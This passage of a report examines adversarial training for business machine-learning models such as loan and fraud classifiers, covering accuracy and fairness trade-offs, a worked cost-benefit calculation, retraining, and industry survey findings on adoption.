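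A company can adjust the balance between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack by changing the share of clean examples in training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling the weight on clean CIFAR-10 pictures raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points for a small network and 0.4 points for a large one. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose by 1.4 points for the small network but fell by 1.6 for the large one, so the company has to test the effect on its own model.

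For business data, the loss ranges from almost nothing with the lending study's mixed training to about five points of detection for the malware detector trained on three attacks.

### Who bears the loss

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes of picture. *GF-Score* (2026) cites Benz and others, who found that these gaps could exceed 30 points. Adversarial training can widen them. According to *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025), Xu and others showed that raising average robustness can create severe disparities between groups of data, in both clean accuracy and robustness.

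Remedies include giving weak classes more weight in training or attacking each class with a different strength. They may reduce overall protection, since *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) cites work that found a trade-off between robustness and fairness.

These studies compare classes such as cats and trucks. A lender also has to compare groups of customers, and adversarial training could plausibly harm some of them. It could teach the model to rely less on stated income, which applicants can falsify, and more on credit history, which they can't. Honest applicants with a good income but little credit history, such as young people and recent immigrants, would then lose their best evidence.

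Suppose a model adds up an income score and a history score and approves any total above 1.2. One honest applicant scores 1.5 for income and 0 for history, and another scores 0.5 and 1. Both total 1.5 and are approved. If adversarial training changes the weights from 1 and 1 to 0.6 and 1.4, the second applicant's total rises to 1.7, but the first's falls to 0.9 and the lender refuses the loan. The lender can check for this by comparing approval rates for honest applicants in each group before and after the training.

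### When the defence pays for itself

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives one million applications a month, of which attackers have altered 1,000. Adversarial training cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 30%, so 300 attacks succeed instead of 900. It also raises the false-alarm rate by 0.5 percentage points, which adds 4,995 reviews among the 999,000 genuine applications.

The defence prevents 600 successful attacks on the lender but adds 4,995 reviews, or about 8.3 reviews per attack prevented. Before training costs, it saves money if a successful attack costs more than about 8.3 times as much as a review. If a review costs $20, a successful attack would have to cost more than about $167. The defence is therefore clearly worthwhile for loans of several thousand dollars, but not for a shop that loses $15 each time somebody abuses a voucher.

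Training costs can be added to the same calculation. If T is the monthly cost of training and testing, the defence pays when

cost of a successful attack > (4,995 × cost of a review + T) / 600

If T is $6,000, the threshold rises only from $167 to $177. The false alarms cost $99,900 a month, so reducing them would save far more than a cheaper training method would. If a review takes 20 minutes, the lender also needs about ten more full-time reviewers.

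The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Successful attacks avoided | Extra reviews | Reviews per attack avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 600 | 4,995 | 8.3 |
| Only 100 attacks a month | 60 | about 5,000 | 83 |
| Attackers adapt, and 70% still succeed | 200 | 4,995 | 25 |
| False alarms rise by only 0.1 points | 600 | 999 | 1.7 |

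A lender should therefore use the success rate of an adaptive attack in this calculation, not the rate for the attack used in training. It also needs a realistic estimate of how often people attack it, which is often the hardest number to find. The calculation leaves out honest customers who give up while waiting for a review.

### Keeping the protection

The lender has to retrain its model from time to time because attackers find new ways to alter inputs and customers' behaviour changes. Retraining on ordinary records alone can undo the defence, as it did for the Android malware detectors, so each retraining needs fresh attacks on the new version of the model.

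The lender should also keep its old attacks and run them against each new version of the model. If an attack that used to fail now succeeds, the new version has lost some protection, and the lender can hold it back. A lender that retrains monthly with ten attack steps uses as much computing in a year as 132 ordinary training runs, instead of 12. Designing a new adaptive attack after each change to the defence may cost more than the computing.

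A change in the economy may be another reason to repeat the tests. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, split Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and stressed periods using the VIX, an index of expected swings in the US stock market. Baviskar trained one decision-tree model on 166,027 calm-period loans and another on 100,976 stressed-period loans, then attacked both with ten-step PGD. The attack lowered ROC AUC by 0.045 for the calm model and 0.088 for the stressed one.

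That is weak evidence that attacks do more harm in a crisis. Both models had a ROC AUC of 1.0 on clean data. Careful tests on Lending Club loans reach only about 0.72, so the data almost certainly revealed which borrowers had defaulted. Neither year included a US recession. According to the abstract, economic losses also worsened more under stress, but in the study's figures expected loss rose by $334 per loan in calm periods and $320 in stressed ones.

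The attack wasn't very realistic either. Expected loss tripled because the models predicted far more defaults, so the attack mainly made good borrowers look risky, which no applicant would want. The study also didn't test adversarial training or retraining. Still, a lender can easily copy the basic idea by reporting its own attack results separately for good and bad years.

### Other ways to spend the money

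The lender can compare adversarial training with other measures by their cost per successful attack avoided. In the invented example, training costs $99,900 a month in reviews and avoids 600 attacks. Suppose the lender runs a $1 automated income check on the 100,000 applications closest to the approval threshold. That costs $100,000, so the check costs less per attack avoided if it stops more than about 600 of the 900 attacks that would otherwise succeed.

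Verifying a field works much like locking it, because the attacker can no longer change it unnoticed. The FraudBench tests of locked fields therefore offer some indirect evidence on verification. For online payments, locking fields helped far more than adversarial training. On loans, only adversarial training helped, because the model relied heavily on fields that borrowers control. A lender would gain most from verifying those fields.

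Limiting the number of applications per person costs little and hinders attacks that need thousands of attempts, but it doesn't stop someone who practises on a substitute model. Human review can catch attacks that no model detects, but reviewers have limited time, and every false alarm from the model uses some of it.

### How many companies use it

It's hard to know how many companies use adversarial training, because surveys mostly cover threats and general precautions. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. About 17% said somebody had got around one of their AI systems, but only five people described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of those cases involved altered inputs. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system. The other two were errors in self-driving cars that may not have been deliberate.

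Half of the practitioners thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely. Those who considered altered inputs irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the data their model received, that the attack didn't fit their use of the model, or that nobody would have a motive. These can be good reasons for a company whose model reads only its own sensors, but not for a lender, whose applicants write the input and profit from a wrong answer.

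Lack of knowledge is another reason. Only 29% of the practitioners said they knew about attacks on machine learning, and five of those who dismissed altered inputs seemed to confuse them with tampering with the training data. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Most of those organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), so other companies may be even less prepared.

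Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in cybersecurity worried more about adversarial attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a company should involve its security staff in the decision and not leave it to the team that builds the model.

Grosse and colleagues found that organisations that had experienced or expected an attack had more precautions in place. Their survey predates the spread of assistants that read emails and web pages from strangers, so its low numbers shouldn't much reassure companies that use such assistants.
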